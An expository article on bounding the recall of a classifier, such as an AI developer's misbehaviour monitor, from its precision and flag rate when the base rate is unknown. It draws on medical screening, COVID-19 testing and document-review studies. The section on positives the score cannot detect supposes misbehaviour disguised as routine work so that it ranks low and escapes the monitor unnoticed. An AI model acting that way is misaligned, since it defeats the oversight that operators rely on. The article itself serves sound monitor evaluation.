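# Bounding a classifier's recall from its measured precision when the base rate is unknown

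## Precision, recall and the base rate

A binary classifier sorts items into those it flags as belonging to a class of interest and those it does not. Examples include spam filters, medical screening tests, and the monitors that AI developers run over their own systems. These monitors, often language models themselves, read an AI system's activity and flag suspected misbehaviour. Precision is the share of flagged items that actually belong to the class, and recall is the share of items in the class that the classifier flags. Precision is much easier to measure because reviewers only have to check the flagged items.

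If 90% of a monitor's alerts are real, its precision is 90%. Precision is a share of the alerts, and missed cases produce no alerts, so this figure alone can't be used to work out how much misbehaviour the monitor missed. In particular, it doesn't mean that the monitor missed about 10%. Estimating the missed share requires a further fact, such as how common the misbehaviour is, which is usually unknown.

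### The four cells

Invented numbers make the gap visible. A monitor reads 100,000 items and flags 1,000 of them, and reviewers find that 900 of the flags are correct. Call an item a positive if it truly belongs to the class, whether or not the monitor flagged it, and a negative otherwise. Write m for the number of positives among the 99,000 items that nobody reviewed. The counts then fit into a two-by-two grid, the confusion matrix:

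| | Positives | Negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false positives) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | m (false negatives) | 99,000 − m (true negatives) | 99,000 |
| Total | 900 + m | 99,100 − m | 100,000 |

Every quantity of interest is a ratio of two entries in this grid. The last two columns of the table below give each ratio's value for two guesses at m.

| Quantity | Meaning | Formula here | m = 100 | m = 8,100 |
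|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, p | share of flagged items that are positives | 900 / 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Flag rate, q | share of all items that the classifier flags | 1,000 / 100,000 | 1% | 1% |
| Recall, r | share of positives that the classifier flags | 900 / (900 + m) | 90% | 10% |
| Miss rate, 1 − r | share of positives that it does not flag | m / (900 + m) | 10% | 90% |
| Omission rate, e | share of unflagged items that are positives | m / 99,000 | 0.1% | 8.2% |
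| Base rate, π | share of all items that are positives | (900 + m) / 100,000 | 1% | 9% |
| False-alarm rate, f | share of negatives that the classifier flags | 100 / (99,100 − m) | 0.10% | 0.11% |

Medical writers call recall "sensitivity", precision "positive predictive value", the base rate "prevalence", and 1 − f "specificity".

Precision equals recall when the flag rate equals the base rate, as Demortier (2016) notes in *Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix*. In the m = 100 column, the monitor happened to flag exactly as many items as there were positives, so its 90% precision does mean that it missed 10% of them. An operator who doesn't know the base rate can't know whether the two rates are equal.

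Demortier also points out that only three of the dozen or so standard measures of a classifier and its population that can be calculated from the grid are independent, and any suitable three determine the rest. Checking the flags gives precision and counting them gives the flag rate, but a third measure is missing. Checking more flags will not supply it, because every value of m from 0 to 99,000 is consistent with the reviews. Statisticians call the values of an unknown quantity that the data and stated assumptions allow, however large the sample, its identified range. Here the identified range for recall is about 0.9% to 100%.

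If reviewers computed recall from only the items they have checked, they would get 100%, because all 900 positives among those items were flagged. This is an extreme case of verification bias, the distortion that arises when reviewers establish true status mainly for flagged items.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Precision depends on the base rate in a way that a short derivation brings out. Take N items. There are πN positives among them, and the classifier flags rπN of these. There are (1 − π)N negatives, and the classifier flags f(1 − π)N of those. Divide the correct flags by the incorrect ones, and N cancels:

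p / (1 − p) = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

This is Bayes' theorem in odds form. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a precision of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The last factor is the odds that an item is positive before we see the classifier's output. The factor r/f, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a positive than a negative.

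A classifier with a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a likelihood ratio of 99. At a base rate of 1%, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the odds that a flagged item is positive are 1 to 1 and precision is 50%. Counting gives the same result, since in 10,000 items the 100 positives yield 99 correct flags and the 9,900 negatives yield 99 false ones. The same classifier has a precision of 99% at a base rate of 50%, where the prior odds are even, and 9% at a base rate of 0.1%.

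Recall enters the equation only through its ratio to the false-alarm rate. A classifier with a recall of 9.9% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% also has a likelihood ratio of 99, so at a base rate of 1% its precision is also 50%. It raises a tenth as many flags and misses nine positives in ten, but checking whether its flags are correct would not distinguish it from the other classifier, however many were checked.

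A classifier can have high precision without being able to tell positives from negatives. If r equals f, the likelihood ratio is 1 and precision equals the base rate, so a program that flags items at random would have 90% precision if 90% of the items were positive. Demortier therefore treats precision above the base rate as a minimum condition for a useful classifier. For misbehaviour that is actually rare, a monitor with 90% precision easily meets that condition but can still have very low recall.

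### The inverse fallacy

Precision is P(positive given flag) and recall is P(flag given positive). The two expressions differ only in word order, and people confuse them. Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy; *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* also lists the names "conversion error" and "confusion hypothesis". For example, someone makes this error if they hear that 90% of alerts are real and conclude that the monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour.

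The best-known evidence comes from medicine, where physicians usually face the reverse problem of working out what a positive result means from how the test behaves. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, put such a problem to an informal group of about 100 physicians. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* (Galloway, 2011) gives the exact figures. A patient has a 1% risk of breast cancer before a mammogram, which detects 79.2% of cancers and correctly clears 90.4% of patients without cancer. If the result is malignant, the likelihood ratio is 79.2/9.6, or 8.25, and the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the probability of cancer is 7.7%. About 95% of the physicians estimated it at around 75%. Their estimate was nearly ten times too high but close to the test's recall, as one would expect if they had confused the probability of a positive result given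 cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive result.

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked physicians how likely a person with a positive test result is to have a disease, given a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 and a false-positive rate of 5%. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) reports that 18% gave the correct answer of 2%, and 45% said 95%. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* explains the correct answer with counts. Testing 1,000 people produces about 50 false positives and one true positive, and 1 in 51 is just under 2%. The question doesn't state the test's recall, and the accepted answer assumes it is near 100%. The popular wrong answer, 95%, is 1 − f, the share of healthy people whom the test clears. This confusion differs slightly from the one in Eddy's problem, but in both cases physicians mistook a property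 of the test for the probability of disease given a positive result.

When Manrai and colleagues repeated the question 36 years later, in 2014, the result was nearly the same. Of 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students, 14 got it right. Another 27 said 95%, according to a passage from their paper quoted in *Medicine's uncomfortable relationship with math* (Greenspun, 2015).

One named fallacy may not explain all this. Galloway gave pathologists a problem close to Eddy's, with a correct answer of 7.5%. Nearly half the consultants who took the survey skipped the question. The 43 who answered gave a mean estimate of 29.7% and a median of 10%. Most of the estimates were below 30%, with a second cluster at 90% and above, and a third of the consultants gave half the correct figure or less. A minority seem to have made a large, specific mistake, while the rest guessed with a good deal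 of scatter. Johnson and Tubau report a related objection to the older explanation that people ignore how common the condition is ("base-rate neglect"). In some versions of the problem, many people give the base rate itself as their answer.

The study closest to reading a monitor's alerts concerns computer-aided detection, software that marks suspected cancers on medical images. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, gave 28 radiologists the base rate of cancer, the recall and false-alarm rate of a hypothetical program, and the program's verdict on a mammogram they could not see. The radiologists' estimates of the chance of cancer were 30 percentage points too high on average. Changing the base rate from 0.5% to 5% made no significant difference to their estimates. They gave estimates above zero even when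 the program had a recall of 100% and had cleared the image, which rules cancer out by definition. Neither base-rate neglect nor the inverse fallacy explained the whole pattern. The safer conclusion is that people handle these quantities badly and that the swap is a common error but not a universal one.

People solve these problems more often when they are presented in counts. Johnson and Tubau report that Cosmides and Tooby got 72% correct answers to a version of the Casscells question that described a sample of 1,000 people and asked for the answer as one number "out of" another. Other experiments with counts reached only about 50%, against 16% for the same problems in probabilities. The grid with its unknown m likewise presents a monitoring claim in counts, and its cell for missed cases makes it hard to overlook that nobody has filled in that number.

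### What carries over to another population

Precision depends on the population as well as the classifier. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) sets out the condition under which recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same in a new population. The positives must look like the old positives and the negatives like the old negatives, so that only their proportions differ. Recall is averaged over positives alone and the false-alarm rate over negatives alone, so changing the proportions affects neither. Precision changes because it is calculated from both groups.

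Brabec and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical classifier with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Putting those values into the odds equation gives a precision of 98.5% at a base rate of 10%, 86% at 1%, 38% at 0.1% and under 6% at 0.01%, while recall stays at 60%. They add that test sets often contain a larger share of positives than real traffic does, so precision measured on them is too high. They recommend measuring recall and the false-alarm rate on the test set, then calculating precision for the base rate expected in use.

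That recommendation depends on the condition about the mix of cases, which can easily fail. Galloway points out that a stain will seem more sensitive and specific in a study that compares a tumour with normal tissue than in one that compares it with a similar-looking tumour. The same problem affects monitors. If a monitor catches 95% of crude misbehaviour and 20% of careful misbehaviour, its recall is 80% when four in five cases are crude and 35% when one in five is, even if the base rate and the monitor stay the same. A classifier's recall is therefore stable only for a particular mix of positives, and its false-alarm rate only for a particular mix of negatives.

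### Two meanings of "false-negative rate"

The term "false-negative rate" can mislead readers because it is used for two different quantities. Most often it means the miss rate, which the reference entry *False Negative Rate* defines as the complement of sensitivity. In the example above, this is m/(900 + m). But some authors divide the same false negatives by the number of unflagged items, which gives the omission rate, m/99,000. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* calls that quantity the "false negative fraction", and Technology Networks' *Sensitivity vs Specificity* calls it the false omission rate, which is less ambiguous.

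Linn and Grunau (2006), in *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty*, use both and distinguish them only by capitalization, with *fnr* for the miss rate and *FNR* for the omission rate. They work through a test for coronary disease with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of about 9%, applied to groups of patients whose doctors suspect the disease to different degrees.

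| Base rate | Precision | Miss rate (*fnr*) | Omission rate (*FNR*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 40% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 87% | 40% | 30.5% |
| 90% | 98% | 40% | 79.8% |

At a base rate of 5%, someone who calls the omission rate a "false-negative rate" could report 2.3% for a test that misses two in five patients with the condition. The gap between the miss rate and the omission rate widens as positives become rarer, because the omission rate equals (1 − r)π/(1 − q) and so shrinks with the base rate however poor the recall. A monitor that never flagged anything would have a miss rate of 100% and an omission rate equal to the base rate, which would be 0.1% if one item in a thousand were positive.

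Gaps of this size turn up in real data. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated that roughly 6% of the comments left standing in 97 popular Reddit communities in 2016–2017 broke widely shared rules against things like personal attacks and bigotry. They also estimated that moderators had removed just under 5% of the comments that broke those rules. Viewed as a classifier, moderation had an omission rate of about 6% and a miss rate of about 95%, and only the miss rate measures how much of the rule-breaking the moderators caught.

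The ambiguity matters for regulation too. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) object in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that this wording lets platforms choose whichever metric makes them look best, and argue that it should be read as requiring them to report precision and recall. An omission rate would be an attractive choice for a platform where violations are rare.

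*Beyond accuracy* (Habibzadeh, 2026) uses a third denominator, defining a population false-negative rate as missed cases divided by everyone tested. In its example, a test given to 1,000 people misses 10 of the 200 who have the disease and returns 650 negative results in total. The miss rate is 10/200 (5%), the omission rate is 10/650 (about 1.5%), and the population false-negative rate is 10/1,000 (1%).

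When a source doesn't state the denominator of an error rate, readers can infer it from how the rate changes with prevalence. *Neutral theory*, a study of how to choose outcome measures for clinical trials, reports a false-negative rate that rose with the prevalence of disease. A miss rate would not rise merely because the disease was more common. The paper also ties its figure to the negative predictive value, so the figure is an omission rate.

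False positives have the same problem. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* warns against interchanging the false-positive rate (the false-alarm rate f) with the false discovery rate (1 − p). For the monitor with 1,000 flags and 100 mistakes, the false discovery rate is 10%, while the false-alarm rate is about 0.1% for either guess at m in the table.

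## What precision and the flag rate imply on their own

### Precision on its own

A precision strictly between 0 and 100% is compatible with every recall above zero. For any such precision p and recall r, we can build a matching population. Suppose the classifier flags T positives. It has precision p if it also flags T(1 − p)/p negatives, and recall r if it misses T(1 − r)/r positives. The number of false positives doesn't restrict the number of false negatives, so both conditions can hold at once. Recall can't be zero, because a precision above zero means the classifier flagged at least one positive.

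The monitor with 1,000 flags, of which 900 were correct, has a recall of 50% if it missed 900 positives, 1% if it missed 89,100, and 0.1% if it missed 899,100. If it read only 100,000 items, it can't have missed 899,100 positives, but that limit comes from the size of the population and doesn't depend on precision. Any lower limit on recall therefore depends on how many items the classifier left unflagged, which an operator can work out from the flag rate.

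### The identity rπ = pq

Precision and recall share a numerator. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (2023), a paper on evaluating classifiers without labelled data, defines both in terms of the probability that an item is flagged and positive. Dividing it by the probability of a flag gives precision, and dividing it by the probability of a positive gives recall. Multiplying each ratio by its denominator gives

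rπ = pq

Each side of the equation is the share of all items that are correctly flagged positives. In the example this is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9% of everything the monitor read. Recall is pq/π, so for a given precision and flag rate it is inversely proportional to the base rate. If there are twice as many positives as the operator assumed, recall is half the operator's estimate.

*Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* considers a setting where nobody has checked any items, so the numerator shared by precision and recall is also unknown. Reviewers who check a monitor's flags measure that numerator directly, which leaves only the base rate π unknown.

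### The sharp range for recall

Every positive is either flagged or unflagged, so the base rate is the sum of two parts:

π = pq + e(1 − q)

The omission rate e could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting those extremes into the equation gives the range for the base rate, and dividing pq by each end gives the range for recall:

pq ≤ π ≤ pq + 1 − q

pq / (pq + 1 − q) ≤ r ≤ 1

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, the lower end is 0.009/0.999, or 0.9%, the same figure that the grid gave earlier.

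Statisticians call this identified range "sharp" because no argument from the same facts could narrow it. If all 99,000 unflagged items are negatives, the monitor caught every positive and recall is 100%. If all 99,000 are positives, the monitor caught only 900 of 99,900 positives and recall is 0.9%. Changing the unflagged items from negatives to positives one at a time gives every possible recall in between. In each of these populations, the monitor raises the same 1,000 flags and reviewers confirm the same 900.

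The next table gives the lower end for other flag rates.

| Flag rate | Lowest possible recall, p = 90% | Lowest possible recall, p = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 47% | 50% |
| 91% | 90% | 91% |

The lower bound on recall never exceeds the flag rate, and equals it only when precision is perfect. Improving the monitor's precision from 90% to 100% would therefore raise its guaranteed recall from 0.9% to 1%. To guarantee 90% recall at 90% precision without further assumptions, the monitor would have to flag about 91% of its inputs.

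Economists know this as a missing-data problem, and the bound goes back to work by Charles Manski in 1989. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, illustrates it with a survey of homeless people. Researchers want to know what share of them have a home six months later, but can find only some of those they first interviewed. The share is lowest if everyone they couldn't find is still homeless, and highest if all of them have homes. A monitor's unflagged items are like the people the researchers couldn't find. Molinari adds that the range narrows only when someone collects a different and better kind of data.

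Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, testing data gave ranges for the infection rate nearly as wide as the monitor's. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) tried to bound the share of people who had been infected by April 6, 2020. By then about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had been tested. Without assumptions about untested people, the range is at least as wide as their share of the population, so it was more than 98 percentage points wide in all three places.

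These bounds treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, relaxes the equivalent assumption for infection tests by allowing them to miss 5% to 30% of the infected people tested. The same adjustment works for reviewers. If they recognise 70% of the positives they look at and never confirm a negative, a confirmed share of 63% means a true precision of 90%. At a low flag rate, this correction hardly changes the range for recall, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from items nobody reviewed.

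### Recall in terms of the omission rate

Substituting the two parts of the base rate into r = pq/π gives a formula with a single unknown:

r = pq / (pq + e(1 − q))

Solving it for e gives the omission rate that a particular recall requires:

e = pq(1 − r) / (r(1 − q))

The table applies this to two monitors with 90% precision, each reading 100,000 items. One raises 1,000 flags and the other raises 10.

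| Recall | Omission rate required, q = 1% | Omission rate required, q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 10,900 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 90% | 1 in 990 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 110 | 1 in 11,100 |
| 10% | 1 in 12 | 1 in 1,230 |

For the monitor with 1,000 flags to have 90% recall, at most one in 990 unflagged items can be positive. For the monitor with 10 flags, the limit is about one in 100,000. That monitor caught nine positives, so a single miss among the 99,990 other items lowers its recall to 90%, and nine misses lower it to 50%. Sampling unflagged items could measure the omission rate, but only if the sample is large enough to detect rates this small.

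The same omission rate can therefore mean very different recall at different flag rates. If one unflagged item in a thousand is a positive, the first monitor has a recall of 90% and the second has a recall of 8%. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, make this point about researchers who screen thousands of abstracts for relevant studies and want to know when they can stop. The paper compares two searches in which 2% of the unread documents are relevant. The number of relevant documents left to find depends on how many documents are unread, so even a perfect estimate of the 2% isn't enough to calculate recall.

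The formula can also show that an assumed omission rate is implausible, as in a disagreement over COVID-19 tests. Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of people with a negative test result were in fact infected. Stoye worked out what this implies for the test's recall among the people who took it. If 10% of them test positive and every positive result is correct, recall is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 53%, when the omission rate is 10%, and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 22%, when it is 40%. The medical literature of the time supported a recall of 70% to 95%. Part of the difficulty was that "false-negative rate" can mean either the omission rate or the miss rate. Manski and Molinari had seen experts quoted as putting that rate at 30% or more, and couldn't tell which one they meant.

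### Flags that are no worse than chance

Recall is at the lower end of the range only in a strange population where every unflagged item is a positive. The mild assumption that flagged items are positives at least as often as items in general, so that p ≥ π, rules this population out. Since r = pq/π, recall must then be at least q, the recall expected from flagging the same fraction of items at random.

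For the example monitor, this raises the lower limit from 0.9% to 1%. The gain is small because the assumption excludes only populations in which more than 90% of the unflagged items are positives, and anyone who thinks misbehaviour is uncommon would already have ruled those out.

Manski and Molinari made the same assumption about infections, that untested people were infected no more often than tested people. This was credible because tests went mainly to people with symptoms or known contacts. The assumption was more useful to them because they wanted the base rate. Together with their assumption about negative results, it cut the highest possible infection rate in Illinois from over 99% to 51.7%. But it did little to show what share of infections testing had found. Only 0.5% of the population had been tested, so if the infection rate was 51.7%, testing had found fewer than 1% of infections.

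An operator could also assume that flags are much better than chance. Stoye does this with an odds ratio, which for a monitor is the odds that a flagged item is a positive divided by the odds that an unflagged item is. A ratio of 1 corresponds to random flagging. For the example monitor, a ratio of at least 10 implies a recall of at least 1.9%. Raising the minimum ratio to 100 raises the minimum recall to 9.9%, and raising it to 1,000 gives about 50%. Guaranteeing 90% recall requires a ratio of about 8,900, which few operators could defend without already knowing the omission rate. Stoye warns that strong assumptions of this kind tighten the bounds but make them less credible.

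### Precision just above the threshold

Many classifiers give each item a score, and the operator flags everything above a threshold. This makes a more useful assumption available: the chance that an item is a positive never rises as its score falls. Let t be the precision among the items just above the threshold. Every unflagged item has a lower score than these, so under the assumption the omission rate is at most t, and

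r ≥ pq / (pq + t(1 − q))

For the example monitor, with an overall precision of 90% and a flag rate of 1%, the bound depends on t as follows.

| Precision just above the threshold, t | Recall is at least |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Low precision at the threshold is therefore evidence of high recall, even though false alarms usually count against a monitor. If reviewers find almost no positives among the lowest-scoring alerts, the assumption implies that positives are even rarer among unflagged items. If nine in ten of those alerts are real, items just below the threshold may be real almost as often, and the monitor could be missing many positives. An operator who raises the threshold until nearly every alert is correct improves precision but loses this evidence about recall.

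The monitor's own 1,000 flags couldn't establish the 90% bound, though. Suppose the 100 wrong flags were the 100 lowest-scoring ones, so that reviewers found no positives near the threshold. If 3% of items near the threshold were positives, a run of 100 negatives would still occur about one time in twenty. Taking t = 3% gives a recall of at least 23%. To support 90%, reviewers would have to check several thousand more items further down the ranking, nearly all of them negatives.

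Breast screening data can be used to check the bound against real cases. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) used a commercial AI system to give 99,489 past examinations from Norway's screening programme a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists had originally read each examination without the AI's score, so the AI did not affect which women received further tests. The records included 883 cancers, found either at screening or within about two years afterwards. The study did not calculate the bound, but it reports the counts needed to do so. The table treats the AI as a classifier that flags every examination at or above a given score.

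| Scores flagged | Flag rate | Precision | Precision in the lowest flagged score | Bound on recall | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 10% | 80% |
| 9–10 | 20.6% | 3.7% | 0.52% | 65% | 86% |
| 8–10 | 29.2% | 2.7% | 0.48% | 70% | 90% |
| 7–10 | 36.9% | 2.2% | 0.14% | 90% | 92% |

The bound holds in every row, and it gets closer to the true recall as precision falls. It is weak in the first row because all the flagged examinations have the same score. The lowest flagged score, t, therefore equals p, and the bound equals the flag rate.

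The cancer rate did not always fall as the score fell. There were 15 cancers among examinations scored 6 and 11 among those scored 7, out of almost the same number of examinations. The bound for scores 7–10 still held because it only requires the average rate below the threshold to be no higher than t. That average was 0.12%, compared with 0.14% at score 7.

In document review, software ranks the documents, reviewers read from the top, and a common rule tells them to stop once recent batches contain few relevant documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives an economic rationale for this rule. If a share x of a batch is relevant, finding one more relevant document takes about 1/x readings, and if batch precision declines steadily, that number won't fall again. But the paper also says that such rules have "no particular connection with recall goals". The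 bound explains why, since a low t supports high recall only when t(1 − q) is small compared with pq, and a rule based on batch precision alone doesn't account for the number of unread documents or the number of relevant ones already found.

Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, simulated 15 stopping methods on 81 completed reviews. Stopping at low batch precision gave an average recall of 76% across the settings they tried, but the middle 80% of results ranged from 16% to 100%. When screening stopped after a fixed number of consecutive irrelevant documents, average recall was 34%. Some of the failures occurred because the rankings placed a new cluster of relevant documents after a long stretch of irrelevant ones, which the assumption about scores rules out. Repke and colleagues suspect that the ranking model had learned to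 recognise one group of relevant documents but had not yet encountered another.

A method from Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did much better in the same simulations and never stopped before reaching its recall target. One of its inventors is also an author of the comparison. The version that relies on the ranking treats recently read documents as a random sample of the unread ones. This is cautious if relevance declines down the ranking, because the documents already read should then contain a higher proportion of relevant ones. The method also accounts for how many documents remain and how much the result could be due to chance. Because it is cautious, reviewers often kept reading long after they had reached the target.

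### Positives that the score cannot detect

The threshold bound fails when some positives score lower than ordinary negatives. Suppose the example monitor has a precision of 0.1% just above its threshold, which gives a bound of 90%, but 500 of its unflagged items are misbehaviour disguised as routine work well enough to rank near the bottom. Reviewers checking items near the threshold would never see these. Recall could then be as low as 60%, and nothing in the flagged items would indicate a problem.

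Positives that merely look the same as negatives to the classifier are less of a threat in principle. They would make up the same proportion of the negative-looking items above the threshold as below it, so if reviewers checked enough items, they would encounter some of these positives, and t would include the ones they recognised. But reviewers who rely on the same evidence as the classifier may miss them too.

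Data from another study of the Norwegian programme show how large the resulting error can be. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) found that the lowest-scoring 70% of examinations contained only 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, but 34.5% of the interval cancers, which were diagnosed after a woman had been cleared and before her next screening was due.

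Suppose a programme flags the other 30% of examinations and counts only the cancers that its radiologists can confirm. It would confirm 5,870 cancers, 93 of them in the lowest-scoring third of its flags. Using the precision in that third as t, it would calculate a recall of at least 90%. But there were 7,789 cancers including interval cancers, so the 5,870 were only 75% of the total. The calculation went wrong because t left out cancers that the radiologists could not see.

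Whether all of these interval cancers count as misses depends on the definition of a positive, since some may not have been visible, or even present, at screening. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* reports a second review of the original images for 429 interval cancers. In 60.6% of cases, the cancer was not visible even in hindsight, and the median AI score was 6.7 out of 10. The 13.1% that radiologists should have caught had a median score of 9.7. Because the AI gave its lowest scores to cancers that human readers also could not see, reviewing AI-flagged images would be a poor way to find what the AI misses.

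### The unachievable region

The results so far assume that the operator knows the flag rate but not the base rate. The opposite case, with a known base rate and an unknown flag rate, has its own constraint. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, proved that some combinations of precision and recall are impossible at a given base rate. Any classifier must satisfy

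p ≥ πr / (1 − π + πr)

The proof uses the fact that a classifier can't flag more negatives than exist. In a population of N items, it flags rπN positives and at most (1 − π)N negatives. Dividing the number of correct flags by the largest possible number of flags gives the right-hand side.

Boyd and colleagues illustrate the limit with an example of 100 positives and 200 negatives. A classifier with 20% precision and 20% recall flags 20 positives and 80 negatives. At the same precision, 40% recall requires 160 false positives, and 50% recall requires flagging all 200 negatives. A recall of 60% would require 240 false positives, which is impossible with only 200 negatives.

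Solving the inequality for recall gives an upper limit:

r ≤ [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

The upper bound on recall is the odds that a flagged item is positive divided by the odds that any item is positive. This bound is below 1 only when the precision p is below the base rate π, so it limits recall only for classifiers that do worse than random flagging. In the example with 300 items, the base rate is 33% and precision is 20%, so recall cannot exceed 50%. For a monitor with 90% precision, the bound would matter only if more than 90% of the items were misbehaviour.

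The impossible combinations also take up little of the precision-recall square when positives are rare. They fill about 31% of it at a base rate of 50%, 5% at a base rate of 10%, and 0.05% at a base rate of 0.1%. Boyd and colleagues were mainly concerned with researchers who compare classifiers by the area under a precision-recall curve, since even the worst possible ranking scores an area equal to the impossible region. Changing a test set from 1% positives to 50% raises that minimum score by about 0.3, even if the classifier stays the same.

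The constraint never puts a lower limit on recall. When precision is equal to or above the base rate, recall can be anything from just above zero to 100%, even if the operator knows the base rate exactly. Recall is determined once the flag rate is known as well. If the example monitor's operator learned that 2% of items were positives, the identity would give a recall of 0.009/0.02, or 45%.

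## What knowledge of the base rate adds

### From limits on the base rate to limits on recall

An operator rarely knows the base rate exactly but may be able to justify a limit on it. Because recall is pq/π, an upper limit on the base rate gives a lower limit on recall, and vice versa. The example monitor's correct flags make up 0.9% of all items. If at most 3% of items are positives, its recall is at least 0.9/3, or 30%. If at least 2% are positives, its recall is at most 45%.

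| What the operator can defend about the base rate | Range for recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% to 100% |
| At most 10% | 9% to 100% |
| At most 3% | 30% to 100% |
| At most 1% | 90% to 100% |
| At least 2% | 0.9% to 45% |
| Between 2% and 3% | 30% to 45% |

An operator who knows the base rate to within a factor of 1.5 therefore knows recall to within the same factor. But to claim 90% recall, the operator would have to rule out any base rate over 1%. A general belief that misbehaviour is rare isn't enough, because most people would call a base rate of 3% rare, and at that rate the monitor misses 70% of the positives.

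The limit on the base rate has to come from a source other than the monitor's flags. It also has to apply to the same items and use the same definition of a positive, because a figure for another deployment, or for only one kind of misbehaviour, limits a different base rate.

### Partial identification

Partial identification means reporting the range that the data and credible assumptions allow, instead of adding assumptions until they yield a single number. Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, recommends starting with weak assumptions that suit the context, working out the bounds they imply, and strengthening the assumptions only to see how far the bounds narrow. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for the usual alternative, which is to report an exact figure that rests on unsupported assumptions.

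To estimate the predictive values of COVID-19 antibody tests, the US Food and Drug Administration assumed that 5% of people had been infected, while acknowledging that nobody knew the true figure. Manski, who discusses this case, gives a range of 0.4% to 52.5% for Illinois on April 24, 2020. A hypothetical test with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a precision of 49% at the assumed base rate, but 7% at the bottom of that range and 95% at the top.

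The Illinois range comes from the method that Manski and Molinari had developed that spring. Besides their assumptions about untested people, they assumed that positive results were always right and that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. They also used the fact that the share of people who have ever been infected can't fall over time.

In the Illinois data for April 6, 19.5% of the people tested had a positive result. At most 40% of the other 80.5% were infected, which adds at most 32.2 points, so no more than 51.7% of tested people were infected. Untested people were infected no more often than that, so 51.7% is also the upper limit on the infection rate for the whole state.

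Stoye kept the assumption about untested people but replaced the one about negative results with the assumption that the test detects between 70% and 95% of the infected people who take it. If 19.5% of tests were positive and the test detected at least 70% of infections, at most 19.5%/0.7, or 27.9%, of tested people were infected. The table compares the two sets of ranges for April 6.

| | Share of tests that were positive | Infection rate, Manski and Molinari | Infection rate, Stoye |
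|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 19.5% | 0.1% to 51.7% | 0.1% to 27.9% |
| New York | 40.8% | 0.8% to 64.5% | 0.7% to 58.3% |
| Italy | 18.4% | 0.3% to 51.0% | 0.2% to 26.3% |

In Italy, 12.5% of people with a confirmed infection had died by April 6. Even with the wider ranges, Manski and Molinari showed that the death rate among all infected people was at most 8.6%, because testing had not confirmed every infection.

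Even Stoye's narrower range provides little information about the share of infections that testing found, which corresponds to a monitor's recall. Confirmed cases in Illinois were about 0.1% of the population, so testing could still have found as few as 0.35% of infections.

Stronger assumptions narrow the ranges further. If infected people's odds of being tested were at least twice those of uninfected people, Stoye's upper limit for Illinois falls from 27.9% to 16.2%, and with five times the odds it falls to 8.9%. *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data* goes further by modelling how people came to take tests. It reports much narrower intervals than Manski and Molinari's, but notes that bounds allowing for errors in the model would be wider.

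### The dispute over predictive values

Stoye mainly objects that Manski and Molinari's assumption about negative results is partly an assumption about the base rate. They assume that between 10% and 40% of people with negative results are infected. The bottom of that range implies that at least 10% of tested people are infected, whatever the test results. The top of the range means that the upper limit on the infection rate can't fall below 40% even if every test comes back negative, which is a strong assumption to make early in an epidemic.

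He also found that the assumption, combined with New York's results, implies that the test detected at most 61% of infections among the people tested on March 16 and at least 63% by April 6. The test may have improved, but Manski and Molinari had no evidence for that and hadn't meant to assume it. Stoye prefers to start from the test's recall because medical researchers study it directly, and because a range for recall doesn't by itself restrict the infection rate.

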